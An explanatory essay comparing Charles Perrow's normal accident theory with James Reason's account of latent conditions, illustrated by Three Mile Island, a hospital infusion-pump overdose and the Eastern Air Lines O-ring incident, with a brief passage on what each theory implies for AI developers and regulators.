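# Perrow's normal accidents and Reason's latent conditions compared, and what each says about AI systems

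## What question were Perrow and Reason trying to answer?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, and James Reason, a British psychologist, both wanted to know why serious accidents keep happening in organisations that train their staff, buy good equipment and spend a great deal on safety. They studied hazardous technologies such as nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacture. Perrow set out normal accident theory in a 1984 book, and Reason developed his account of latent conditions in the late 1980s and the 1990s. Both thought that the usual explanation, a broken part or a careless worker, missed deeper causes. They disagreed about whether anyone can find those causes in time to do something about them.

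*To Err is Human* (2000), the Institute of Medicine's study of errors in health care, describes an accident in an American operating theatre that is small enough to follow from start to finish. Before a heart operation, a nurse set up three infusion pumps, which feed a drug into a vein at a set rate. She had joined the hospital a few weeks earlier, and she took particular care because one pump was a slightly different model from those she knew. The anaesthetist usually arrived while she was finishing and could check the pumps. That morning an earlier operation had delayed him, so he glanced at the set-up and took the nurse's word for it.

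Halfway through the surgery the patient's blood pressure rose. The anaesthetist started a drug pump to bring it down, saw no drips, found a closed clamp on the tube and opened it. Just then an alarm went off on another pump, whose tube also had a closed clamp. When he turned back after dealing with that, the drug from the first pump was flowing freely into the patient. The team treated the overdose and the patient recovered.

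### The view both men opposed

Most people who hear this story look for the person who made the mistake, and so did the people involved. When a hospital committee reviewed the case two weeks later, the anaesthetist was convinced that the nurse had fitted the tubing wrongly, and the nurse felt that the anaesthetist had failed to check the pumps. Nobody could settle the matter, because someone had thrown the tubing away and the hospital's engineers found the pump in working order. According to the Institute of Medicine, a typical response would have been to retrain the nurse.

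People reason about much larger accidents in the same way. They look for the immediate cause of a disaster, either a part that broke or a person who made a mistake, and then they install a better part or train the person better. They may also add another safeguard, meaning any device, rule, check or person meant to stop a fault from causing harm. In *Human error*, Reason (2000) called the half of this view that deals with people the "person approach" and listed its standard remedies as frightening posters, extra procedures, disciplinary measures, the threat of litigation, retraining and public shaming.

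Perrow came to the subject through the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water in March 1979 and much of its core melted. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, recorded how quickly people blamed the control room operators. Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, told a press conference that a single valve had failed and that the operators had then failed to follow procedures. Britain's energy secretary put the accident down to "stupid errors". The President's Commission, the official inquiry, blamed everyone, but the operators most. Perrow had a case to argue, and his account is not neutral. But he could also cite consultants from the Essex Corporation, who studied the same human errors for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and traced them to poor equipment design, poorly presented information, and inadequate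 emergency procedures and training.

The operator-error view lasts partly because it suits people. Reason observed that blaming an individual is more satisfying than blaming an institution, and that managers have an obvious interest in separating a worker's act from the company's responsibility. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, pointed out that blaming operators saves the company money and effort, because it then needs only to replace or retrain them and can leave alone the conditions in which they work.

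The Institute of Medicine cites Perrow's estimate that human error plays some part in 60 to 80 per cent of accidents, but that part may be large or small, and the people who err need not be operators. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, used an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body. The analysts identified 387 root causes and classed 52 per cent of them as problems of human performance. Adding faulty design and manufacture brought the human-made share to 92 per cent, but Reason reckoned that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent.

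The true share of accidents in which an operator did something wrong must be higher than that last figure. The figure matches the share of causes that the analysts attributed to failure to follow procedures (16 per cent of the 52), and they would presumably have counted a mistake made for lack of training under training instead. The figures still count against the operator-error view, because the largest group of human performance problems (43 per cent) consisted of deficient procedures or documentation, which retraining operators does not fix.

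### Safeguards, active failures and remote decisions

Designers of hazardous operations usually use several safeguards in succession, so that one can stop what another lets through. Engineers call this defence in depth. In *How Complex Systems Fail*, Cook (1998) counted the training and knowledge of staff, policies, certificates and work rules among these safeguards, as well as backup systems.

The operating theatre had layers of this kind. The anaesthetist's inspection was meant to catch mistakes in the nurse's set-up, but that morning it was only a glance. The alarm, another safeguard, worked, but it warned of a blocked tube on one pump while the danger was an open tube on another. The team's response after the overdose began finally protected the patient. A further layer may have been missing, since neither the nurse nor the anaesthetist knew whether a pump could have a built-in mechanism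 to prevent free flow.

Reason pointed out in 1990 that defence in depth protects a plant against almost any single failure, but also makes it hard for the operators to see what is happening inside. They come to spend most of their time watching displays rather than handling the process. When several things go wrong at once, they may not be able to tell what state the plant is in.

Reason used the term active failure for an error or violation that is committed by someone in direct contact with the system and has an immediate bad effect. A violation, unlike an error, is a deliberate departure from a rule. In the hospital case, the obvious candidates are the two that the people involved put forward: a tube that the nurse had fitted wrongly, and the anaesthetist's failure to check the pumps adequately before he turned them on. The Institute of Medicine calls the free flow itself the active error.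 This is a loose use of the term, since free flow is not something a person does, but it is understandable because nobody ever established which human act, if any, let the drug run.

Active failures are the errors of front-line staff, such as pilots, train drivers, ships' crews, control-room operators and nurses. Reason distinguished these people from others whose decisions affect the same equipment from a distance, often years earlier. This second group includes designers, senior managers, regulators and, less obviously, maintenance staff. In the hospital case, other people had chosen the pumps, drawn up an operating schedule that may have left the anaesthetist too little time, and decided how much training a new nurse would get before her first heart operation. Nobody had written a standard checklist for the nurse and the anaesthetist to go through together. Retraining the nurse would have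 left nearly all of these weaknesses in place. Reason called them latent conditions because they lie dormant until they combine with a trigger.

### How Perrow and Reason came to the question

Perrow (1925–2019) had studied organisations for two decades before he turned to accidents. He was known for a textbook, *Complex Organizations*, and for his interest in who holds power inside organisations. After Three Mile Island, he prepared an invited paper for the President's Commission on the organisational side of the accident. In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalled deciding quickly that "something other than power was at work here". He was struck by how complex the plant was and how closely its parts were tied together, so that small local failures could spread and bring down the whole.

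Perrow looked for a theory that would explain this, found no coherent one in engineering or social science, and set out to write one. The result was *Normal Accidents* (1984), which covers fields ranging from nuclear power to shipping to DNA research. Perrow was an outsider in all of these technical fields, and according to a published abstract of the book, experts may find errors in it.

Reason started from a small everyday mistake. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces his career from two years of medical studies, through a psychology thesis on motion sickness and disorientation, to an afternoon in the early 1970s when he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot while making tea and feeding his cat. He noticed that the mistake was far from random, because he had been doing two similar jobs side by side and had carried a step from one into the other. He began to record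 his own slips, recruited his wife and students to do the same, and used the results to build a classification of human error.

A run of disasters in the 1980s turned Reason's attention to organisations. Two British inquiries mattered especially to him, one into the capsizing of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* at Zeebrugge and the other into the fire at King's Cross underground station in London. Investigators had usually concentrated on the crew or staff on duty, but these inquiries, as Reason read them, found that those people had inherited defects created by poor design, conflicting goals and bad management. By then Reason was working with John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, who supplied the idea of defence in depth. Reason's book *Human Error* appeared in 1990.

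Perrow and Reason's later disagreement seems to start here, though that may be hindsight. Reason had learned from his mistake with the teapot that errors follow patterns, which people can look for. Perrow had studied an accident that baffled even the reactor builder's experts while it was happening.

### The dispute

Perrow holds that some accidents result from a system's structure, so good staff, equipment and management cannot rule them out. Reason holds that accidents come from weaknesses created by earlier decisions, and that people can find and correct many of these weaknesses before they cause harm.

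Perrow and Reason both limited their claims. Perrow called accidents "normal" only in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not plan and cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that there is so little slack that a disturbance spreads before anyone can intervene. By "normal" he meant inherent in such a system, however rare the accidents are. He thought most accidents were preventable, including the nuclear disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima, which he considered failures of management. Reason said that dormant weaknesses "can be identified and remedied before an adverse event occurs". But he never promised an end to accidents, and he accepted that people will go on making errors and that nobody can foresee every trigger.

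Perrow and Reason disagree about whether an organisation that has done everything Reason asks would still be prone to serious accidents simply because of how its parts fit together.

For the hospital pumps the answer is probably "few". A checklist, a less crowded schedule and a pump that cannot free-flow would deal with most of what went wrong, so the case fits Reason's account well. Someone who had read Perrow would also notice that two closed clamps and one late arrival, each trivial, happened within the same few minutes, and that an alarm sounded on a harmless pump while another pump was delivering an overdose. That reader might ask whether the operation needed three separate pumps, which is a modest question about equipment, but at a nuclear plant the same reasoning leads to asking whether the plant should exist.

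Perrow argued that if a system is both complex and tightly coupled and can kill hundreds of people at once, its owners should abandon it, scale it back sharply, or redesign it so that its parts interact more simply and failures cannot spread. Reason's account implies that organizations should encourage staff to report mishaps and near misses, look for the weaknesses behind them, and fix those weaknesses before something triggers an accident.

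Repairing a technology costs much less than giving it up, and most organisations will prefer repair for that reason alone. Perrow objected that repair can go wrong in the systems where it matters most. After Three Mile Island, experts issued new instructions on when operators should cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow reported that some months later the new instructions proved dangerous when operators followed them at another plant, and the experts went back to something close to the old ones. He also argued that extra hardware, such as added warnings and safeguards, makes a system more complex and so may help to create new kinds of accident. If he was right about a given technology, a programme of inspection and repair will make it look safer each year without removing the danger. But giving up a technology he was wrong about means losing something useful needlessly.

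Companies that develop AI, and the governments that regulate them, now face this choice. Developers cannot fully explain why a large AI model produces a given output, yet they connect such models to other software and let them act faster than a human supervisor can follow. They usually rely on defence in depth: they test models before release, filter requests and answers, and have a person or another model monitor what happens. If Reason's account holds for these systems, developers can reasonably respond to a harmful failure by tracing the weakness, correcting it and keeping the system in use. If Perrow's holds, some combinations of model, tools and speed will keep producing accidents that no amount of testing would have caught, and developers should simplify them, slow them down or keep them out of use. Regulators, likewise, can require audits and incident reports, or they can forbid certain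 uses.

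## What makes an accident "normal" in Perrow's theory?

Perrow used "normal accident" and "system accident" interchangeably to mean an accident caused by two or more failures interacting in a way that nobody anticipated. Each failure may be trivial, and the system may have a safeguard against each, but together the failures bypass the safeguards and leave the people in charge unsure what is happening.

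Most accidents are of a simpler kind that Perrow called component failure accidents, in which one or more parts fail and the consequences follow in an expected order. In the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) mentions a worker in a Wyoming uranium mine who was walking with a probe over his shoulder when a reversing bulldozer ran him down. An accident like that is easy to foresee. Perrow also counted more than machinery as parts. His list, which he shortened to DEPOSE, covers design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and materials, and the environment, so a misleading manual is a failed part just as a cracked pipe is.

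The distinction does not depend on how many people die. By Perrow's figures, the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He did not class it as a system accident, because designers, managers and workers had all made large and avoidable mistakes. He did class several nuclear close calls as system accidents.

An accident can be "normal" in Perrow's sense and still be rare. He wrote, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once." His account of how often such accidents happen varied. In 1981 he wrote that they were infrequent "but far from rare", and he expected the American nuclear industry to have about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents within five years. In the book he called system accidents "uncommon, even rare".

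### Interactions that nobody can see

In the 1981 article, Perrow treated interactive complexity and tight coupling as a single property. He separated them in the book, and the theory depends on this distinction because a system can have either one without the other.

Perrow called an ordinary, expected connection a linear interaction. One step feeds the next, and a worker who sees a step fail knows what else will be affected. Complex interactions fall outside that familiar sequence, and they include planned connections that people encounter so rarely that they forget them. Complex systems have a greater number of complex interactions than other systems do, but even in the most complex systems the great majority of interactions are linear.

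Physical proximity is one feature that makes complex interactions more likely. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* was going up the Mississippi near New Orleans when it grazed a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be where an oil tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, where the heat thinned it, and then leaked past the packing around a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. Nobody had designed a connection between the cargo and the engine. Later, trained firefighters opened a door, met a series of explosions and retreated. Three small gas tanks just inside the door, empty except for a residue, had burst in the heat, but the firefighters thought oil vapour was exploding.

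Several parts or safeguards can also fail at once from a shared cause, which engineers call a common-mode failure. Perrow pointed out that an earthquake or even a storm could knock out both a nuclear plant's main power supply and its backup.

Feedback loops cause trouble in a different way. Researchers at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, discussed them in a 2010 review of accident theories. A chemical plant may save energy by sending waste heat from one stage of a process back to an earlier one. A small rise in temperature can then grow as it goes round the loop, or an automatic control may cancel it. But the control can keep the readings normal while the underlying fault remains, so operators discover the fault late and struggle to diagnose it.

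Operators also often have to rely on indirect information. NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks on North America, used to send its command posts a continuous test message to confirm that the line was working. The message had the same format as a real warning, with a zero in the space for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip changed the zero to a 2, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's staff had no monitor showing what the equipment was actually sending, so they knew only what they had set it to send.

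Perrow's full list of features that make a system complex also includes interconnected subsystems, controls that affect one another, supplies that are hard to substitute, and processes that even specialists only partly understand. The list does not include size or sophistication. He wrote that building an F-16 fighter is far from simple but still linear, and he rated universities as complex. A connection outside the normal sequence is also not enough to make a system complex if people can see it. A crane operator, for example, knows what will happen if the cable breaks while a heavy load is over a boiler, so he avoids that route when he can.

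### Too little time to recover

Coupling determines what happens once the failures interact. In a loosely coupled system, people can stop, think and improvise. Perrow listed several signs of a tightly coupled system.

The clearest sign of tight coupling is that the process cannot be delayed. In the Babcock and Wilcox reactors used at Three Mile Island, the steam generators could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water supply. Perrow gave times of 15 and 30 minutes for two other firms' designs. Another sign is a fixed sequence. A bakery cannot bake bread before the dough rises, while a student can often take courses in a different order. There may also be only one way to do the job. Two trains heading towards each other on a single track, for example, cannot steer around each other.

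Tightly coupled systems also have little slack. SINTEF's example is just-in-time production, in which a company keeps almost no stock. This saves money, but one late delivery can stop the whole production line.

Because staff have so little room to improvise, designers have to build in reserves beforehand. Staff can sometimes improvise, however, as at Three Mile Island, where they kept coolant moving with two pumps not designed for the purpose. One failed fairly quickly, but the other ran for days.

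Companies accept complexity and tight coupling for their benefits, usually efficiency. Perrow cited Canada's CANDU reactors as reportedly more forgiving than the American designs but far less efficient.

### The four-cell chart

Perrow put the two properties on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex along one side and coupling from loose to tight along the other. A selection of his placings looks like this:

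| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, power grids, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms, welfare agencies |

In Perrow's theory, accidents are "normal" in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, such as nuclear plants. A dam is tightly coupled but linear. When part of it gives way, engineers understand what will follow, even if they can't stop it. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, because a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end, and the work can usually wait for a repair. Universities are complex, since their departments, committees and students affect one another in ways nobody planned. But they are loosely coupled, because someone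 else can teach an absent lecturer's class and a dean can withdraw a bad decision.

Perrow classified systems by judgement, and his classifications were not always consistent. His encyclopedia entry lists marine transport among the complex and tightly coupled systems to which the theory applies, but his chart puts it on the linear side. The entry also describes mining as linear, although the chart shows it as complex.

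A system's complexity and coupling can also change during an accident. In November 2004 the crew of Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform, lost control of a gas well during an operation that its planners had not thought particularly complex or dangerous. The crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas rising through the sea. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but a shutdown meant to prevent a gas explosion had cut it off. SINTEF's researchers concluded that complexity and coupling may be less stable than Perrow implied.

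### Three Mile Island, failure by failure

A reactor like those at Three Mile Island has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carries heat from the reactor core to the steam generators, where the heat boils water in the secondary circuit. The steam drives a turbine.

Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island: a breakdown in the secondary circuit, closed valves on the emergency water supply, a relief valve that stuck open, and an indicator light that led the operators to think the relief valve had shut. Each would have been easy to handle alone. The first three had happened before, and the light was a newly installed safety device.

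The President's Commission report *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* gives the order of events. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators began to stop, probably because water had leaked into an air system that controlled some valves. The turbine shut down automatically. With less heat leaving the primary circuit, the water in it grew hotter and expanded, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve, as designed. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down. That ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the core kept producing about 6 per cent of the earlier heat, and the core would overheat unless water carried this heat away.

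Three emergency pumps had started, and an operator saw them running. But a valve on each supply line was closed, and no water was getting through. He did not notice the two lights showing that the valves were closed, one of which was covered by a maintenance tag.

Thirteen seconds into the accident, the pressure had dropped far enough for the relief valve to close, but it stuck. Staff had added an indicator light after an earlier failure of the valve, but the light showed only whether the valve had received a signal, not whether it was open or closed. The light worked as designed, the operators assumed that the valve was shut, and all four failures were now in place.

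Cooling water was escaping through the open valve. After two minutes, emergency pumps began pouring about 1,000 gallons a minute into the primary circuit. The operators had no instrument that directly measured the water level in the core, so they judged it from the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure in the circuit. That level was rising. They had been trained not to let the tank fill completely, or "go solid", because the pressure would then be hard to control and might damage the system. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, an operator shut one down and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

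The level had risen at first because the water was heating up and the pumps were adding more. Soon the water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressuriser. The reading was therefore correct, but it made the core seem to have plenty of water when it was losing water.

The other signals didn't help either. More than a hundred alarms went off within minutes. The drain pipe from the relief valve was hot, which should have pointed to an open valve, but a slight leak had kept it hot for some time. After eight minutes an operator found the closed emergency valves and opened them, which gave the crew one more thing to explain. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because steam was passing through them, the operators again followed their training and switched them off, which stopped the forced flow of water through the core.

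At 6.22 a.m. someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, 2 hours and 22 minutes after it began. Perrow credited the idea to someone who had just arrived, but the President's Commission could not establish whose idea it was, and one operator testified that the crew had run out of other things to try. By 6.48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been above the water.

Perrow and the Commission largely agreed on the sequence of events but disagreed about the operators. The Commission held that the operators should have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature that they were losing coolant, and it blamed their training for their failure to do so. Perrow thought the loss of coolant was obvious only in hindsight. He noted that some of Babcock and Wilcox's own experts shared the operators' fear of going solid, although an engineer at another utility had described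 much the same sequence in 1977.

The Commission's findings also make the count of four failures look too neat. It concluded that eight minutes without emergency feedwater had no significant effect on the outcome, apart from adding to the confusion. The damage came mainly from a stuck valve, a misleading light and the decision to cut back the cooling water. That still meets Perrow's definition, which requires only two interacting failures. But an ordinary repair, fitting a light that showed the valve's real position, might have prevented nearly all of the damage.

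### More combinations than anyone can check

Perrow did not think more careful analysis would solve the general problem, because there are too many combinations of failures to analyse. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves, and that they expected to find one or two in the wrong position at times. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs (1,000 × 999 ÷ 2), 166,167,000 triples (1,000 × 999 × 998 ÷ 6) and about 41 billion sets of four. An analyst who spent one minute on each combination, day and night, would need just under a year for the pairs and about 316 years for the triples. This count treats every part as either working or broken, but real parts can fail in several ways, and the timing matters.

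Standard methods avoid this difficulty by examining one part at a time. As SINTEF's researchers describe failure mode and effect analysis, the analyst asks how each component might fail and what would follow. That should catch many component failure accidents, but it can easily miss interactions. Operator training had the same limit in 1981. Perrow reported that nuclear operators practised for accidents the designers had anticipated, generally with one major cause, and that simulators did not cover multiple failures.

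A large system can often have three parts out of order at once, even though any particular three are very unlikely to be out together. Suppose that each of 1,000 parts is out of order on one day in a thousand, independently of the rest. At least three parts will then be out together on about 8 per cent of days, or 29 days a year, although any three named in advance will be out together on only one day in a billion.

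Nearly all of these coincidences do nothing. An assembly line with 1,000 parts has as many triples as a reactor with 1,000 parts, but most are harmless and workers can foresee the effects of the others, so nobody needs a list. The number of combinations matters only when some are dangerous and people cannot tell which. Perrow's argument therefore depends on hidden interactions as well as a large number of parts. This also suggests reducing the danger by ruling out many combinations at once. For example, moving two pieces of equipment into separate buildings can remove a whole class of interactions without anyone identifying each one.

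### Who should decide in an emergency?

If nobody can prevent every dangerous combination, an organisation will have to cope with some as they happen. Perrow argued that this is also hard in a complex, tightly coupled system, because such a system needs two opposite kinds of management.

Complex systems need decentralised decisions. The people closest to the equipment have the best chance of making sense of an odd set of small faults, and they need to be free to depart from the manual. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads so fast that everyone must respond immediately and together, usually by following instructions prepared in advance. This requires centralised decisions, since only the top of the organisation can see the whole system. A dam can be run centrally, a university can leave decisions to its departments, and an assembly line can work either way. A nuclear plant is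 both complex and tightly coupled, so it needs centralised and decentralised decisions at the same time.

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back the emergency water because they promptly applied a rule they had learned, as centralised control requires. The rule was wrong for that accident. Freedom to ignore it would have helped only if someone in the control room had understood what was happening, and it seems that nobody did for more than two hours.

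Perrow recognised the need for both kinds of control but "could not find a way to have both". He saw that designers and managers tended to choose centralisation, and he worried that dangerous technologies would encourage authoritarian organisations. By 2001 he was calling the combination "difficult, and perhaps impossible". Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous and complex operations with very few serious accidents, believe that some of these organisations manage it, and Perrow's "perhaps" leaves some room for that view.

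### Certain, or only impossible to rule out?

Perrow moved between two claims without saying so. The stronger is that a system accident is certain, given enough time, and the weaker is that nobody can reduce the risk to zero. He made the stronger claim in 1981, when he wrote that normal accidents were "bound to occur at some plant at some time", and again twenty years later, when he wrote that an accident at Three Mile Island had been "eventually inevitable" however hard people tried. AHRQ PSNet, an American patient-safety website, gives a similar account of his theory, in which a major accident becomes more probable over time whatever people do to improve safety.

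Perrow's argument supports the weaker claim. If parts keep failing, some dangerous combinations of failures are hidden, and nobody can check every combination, then nobody can show that the risk is gone, and it would be surprising if it were.

More is needed to show that an accident is certain. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short note on the book, objects that complexity and coupling are standing conditions, which cannot produce an event such as an accident on their own. Perrow has a fair answer, since he also assumed that something in every system will eventually fail and trigger one. The harder problem for the claim of certainty is that the yearly risk may fall.

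Suppose a plant has a constant 1-in-1,000 chance of a system accident each year. The chance of at least one accident in *n* years is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. Over 40 years it is about 4 per cent for one plant and about 98 per cent for 100 such plants. If engineers instead learn from experience and cut the yearly risk by a tenth every year, the risks for all future years add up to only about 1 per cent, so a single plant would probably never have a system accident, even if it ran for ever.

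Perrow's own examples suggest that this kind of learning happens. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could use separation rules and narrow routes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine. He accepted that engineers might eventually make nuclear plants highly reliable. But he thought that risky systems were growing in number and scale, and that competition was pushing companies to run them faster and hotter.

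Even an inevitable accident need not become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government calculated that 17 releases at American plants in 20 years had the same catastrophic potential. None killed people on that scale, because a disaster also requires other conditions, such as wind blowing toward people nearby who have had no warning.

Perrow may not have needed the strong claim, since his case for giving up some technologies rests largely on how much harm a single accident could do.

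## How do latent conditions lead to accidents in Reason's account?

Like Perrow, Reason thought a serious accident in a well-defended system needs several failures at once, but he paid more attention to how long most of them had existed. He traced them step by step from a decision at senior level to the accident.

An incident at Eastern Air Lines illustrates each step. In May 1983, one of the airline's jets lost oil pressure in all three engines while flying from Miami to Nassau. Two engines stopped in flight, and the third failed at about the time the crew landed safely. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) explains the failures, drawing on the official investigation. The night before, mechanics had replaced the master chip detector, a part that detects engine wear, in each engine. None of the new detectors had its O-rings, the seals that stop oil from leaking out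 around it.

### From a senior decision to a missing seal

Reason's 1990 framework has five levels. Senior decision makers set an organisation's goals, and line managers pursue them in their departments. Together they create the conditions in which staff and machines do the productive work, and defences guard against harm from that work. Larouzee and Le Coze report that the scheme began in a pub in 1987, when Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason added holes.

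Senior managers have to divide limited money, people, equipment and time between production and safety. Reason thought the two goals were compatible in the long run, but that managers tend to favor production when the goals conflict in the short run. Spending on production brings quick and fairly certain results, while spending on safety brings few visible ones, partly because chance strongly affects whether a weakness leads to an accident. When managers get bad news, they may blame it on careless operators and point to the safety devices they have already installed.

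Managers at Eastern had received such bad news before the Nassau flight, from eight incidents in which O-rings were defective or a mechanic had installed a detector wrongly. The airline's director of propulsion engineering consulted his counterparts at other airlines and reported that they used essentially the same maintenance procedure without having the same engine shutdowns. The airline concluded that the procedure was sound and the mechanics were at fault. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American airlines, also blamed individual mechanics.

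The comparison was sensible, but it seems to have missed how Eastern's mechanics worked. Their work card required them to fit new O-rings and initial that step. In practice they took detectors from the foreman's cabinet that already had new O-rings on, apparently fitted by their supervisor. They initialled the step anyway, so nobody was clearly responsible for checking the seals. Line management had left other gaps. Detectors in the stockroom came without O-rings, and the card required a leak check without giving a duration. Managers had posted guidance about O-rings on notice boards and kept a copy on the general foreman's desk, but nobody made sure that each mechanic had read it.

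On the night before the flight the cabinet was empty, so the mechanics fetched detectors from the stockroom, in sealed packets tagged as serviceable, and installed them by feel in poor light. Their active failure was not looking for O-rings. They then ran the engines to check for leaks, but too briefly for oil to show. Because they had done the same thing to all three engines, which should have backed one another up, all three failed from a shared cause.

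In 2000 Reason described two ways in which latent conditions cause harm, and both appear here. Some conditions provoke mistakes, as the poor light and the habit of using ready-made parts did. Others leave lasting gaps in the safeguards, such as a leak check with no set duration. The popular picture of the theory shows these gaps as holes in slices of Swiss cheese, and an accident gets through only when the holes line up. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, studying accidents such as the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* persuaded Reason that gaps in the safeguards could lead to disaster without any active failure.

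The Eastern case also helps explain why Reason changed his terms. In 1990 he wrote about latent "failures" and assumed they came mainly from the errors of senior decision makers. He later switched to "conditions" on Wreathall's advice, because a decision can create a weakness without being a mistake. Putting the O-rings on in advance looks helpful, for example, and it became dangerous only when the cabinet was empty.

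### Why look for conditions rather than triggers?

Reason compared latent conditions to "resident pathogens", which a person can carry without falling ill until stress or a toxin helps to bring on a disease. He drew five assumptions from the comparison:

1. The more latent conditions a system contains, the more likely an accident is.
2. Systems that are more complex, tightly coupled and opaque contain more latent conditions, although a simpler system may need fewer of them for an accident because it has fewer defences.
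3. The higher a person's position in an organisation, the more opportunity that person has to create latent conditions.
4. It is virtually impossible to foresee all the local triggers, but people can assess latent conditions "given adequate access and system knowledge".
5. Safety specialists would therefore achieve more by finding and removing latent conditions than by trying to prevent active failures.

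The practical advice at the end of the list depends mostly on the contrast between triggers and conditions. For example, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in March 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, and 193 people died, according to *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British government summary. One trigger Reason identified was that the ship lay nose-down because of an unusually high tide and a dock that did not suit it. Few inspectors would have anticipated that combination. But the crew was also overworked and short-handed, and managers were pressing it to keep to a tight schedule, conditions that an inspector could have discovered on any ordinary day.

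Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, said that "the disease of sloppiness" had affected the company's management from top to bottom, as the Los Angeles Times' *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'* reported. He also held three crew members partly responsible.

Removing latent conditions also reduces the need to work out which combinations are dangerous. Suppose a plant has 40 latent conditions, and any two of them could cause an accident given the right trigger. That makes 780 dangerous pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2). If inspectors remove 20 of the conditions, only 190 pairs remain, a cut of about three-quarters, and they don't have to examine any pairs to achieve it. This assumes that the conditions they find matter as much as the ones they miss. If the most dangerous conditions are also the best hidden, the gain is much smaller.

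The requirement of "adequate access and system knowledge" is therefore hard to meet. To see the danger at Eastern, someone had to know that the foreman's detectors came with O-rings, that the stockroom's did not, and that mechanics initialled the step either way. Different people dealt with these facts in their jobs. Woods and colleagues add that people easily overlook such factors, or explain them away, when they don't know that an accident will follow.

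### Types and tokens

Reason also took the distinction between types and tokens from Patrick Hudson of Leiden University, who first applied it to accidents. A type is a general kind of failing, and a token is one particular result of it. For example, deficient training is a type, and its tokens are the weaknesses it produces in the workplace, such as staff who do not understand the system or misjudge its hazards.

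The same weakness can be a token at one level and a type at the next. Time pressure, for example, may be a token of bad training, but it is also a type that produces unsafe acts, such as a skipped check or a misread label. Reason thought that a condition like this could provoke an almost unlimited number of unsafe acts, most of them unforeseeable. He therefore considered it futile to try to stop particular acts from happening again, and called this "tokenism". In 2000 he compared it to swatting mosquitoes one by one instead of draining the swamp where they breed.

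Eastern and its regulator had focused on tokens, blaming each incident on the mechanic involved. The underlying type was that nobody was clearly responsible for the O-rings. Giving one person that job would have guarded against both a mechanic who forgot the O-rings and one who assumed they were already there.

Reason claimed only that correcting a type could "in principle" remove a large class of tokens. In his account, a type can produce many tokens, but a token can also come from several types, so correcting one type may not remove it. Time pressure, for example, can result from poor scheduling, inadequate procedures or maintenance failures as well as bad training. A company that fixes its training may find its staff just as rushed because the schedule hasn't changed. A type also has to be specific enough for someone to act on. "Nobody owns the O-ring check" describes a problem someone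 can fix, while "deficient training" could describe almost any organisation after an accident.

### How would managers find out?

Managers can correct a latent condition only if they hear about it. Reason described four feedback loops that could carry information about safety back to senior decision makers. He numbered them from the end of the accident sequence towards its beginning.

| Feedback loop | What it reports | Reason's assessment in 1990 |
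|---|---|---|
| Loop 1 | Accidents and injuries that cost working time | Most organisations have it, but the information is usually too little and too late |
| Loop 2 | Unsafe acts, found by audits | Possible, but the results usually reach only supervisors |
| Loops 3 and 4 | Latent conditions in the workplace and in line departments | Rarely in place |

Reason thought feedback loops 3 and 4 mattered most because they provide information about the early stages of a possible accident. Accident reports arrive after the harm, and a well-protected plant may produce very few of them. Audits of unsafe acts come earlier, but they list individual acts (tokens). Information about schedules, procedures, training and equipment can reach managers before anyone has made a mistake, and it concerns general kinds of failure (types), which managers have the authority to change.

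Feedback also depends on people's willingness to give it and act on it. Reason thought the Soviet Union's complete lack of a culture of reporting mishaps contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. He used the sociologist Ron Westrum's classification of how managers respond to reported problems. In a denial, managers punish the person who raises a problem or dispute what that person saw. In a repair, they admit the problem but treat it as local, perhaps by disciplining an operator or modifying one piece of equipment. In a reform, they accept that the problem is general and change the whole system.

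At Eastern, loop 1 had worked eight times. The reports reached people with the authority to act, but they treated the trouble as a fault in individual mechanics, a response Westrum calls a repair.

### What exactly can people correct?

Reason thought that people could find and remedy latent conditions, but he did not think that organisations could stop making bad decisions. In 1990 he wrote that even in the best-run organisations a significant number of influential decisions would prove mistaken, and that the task was to detect their harmful consequences and recover from them. Some unsafe acts would also continue to occur, so every hazardous system would still need defences. In *Understanding adverse events* (1995), he wrote that managing human risks "will never be 100% effective".

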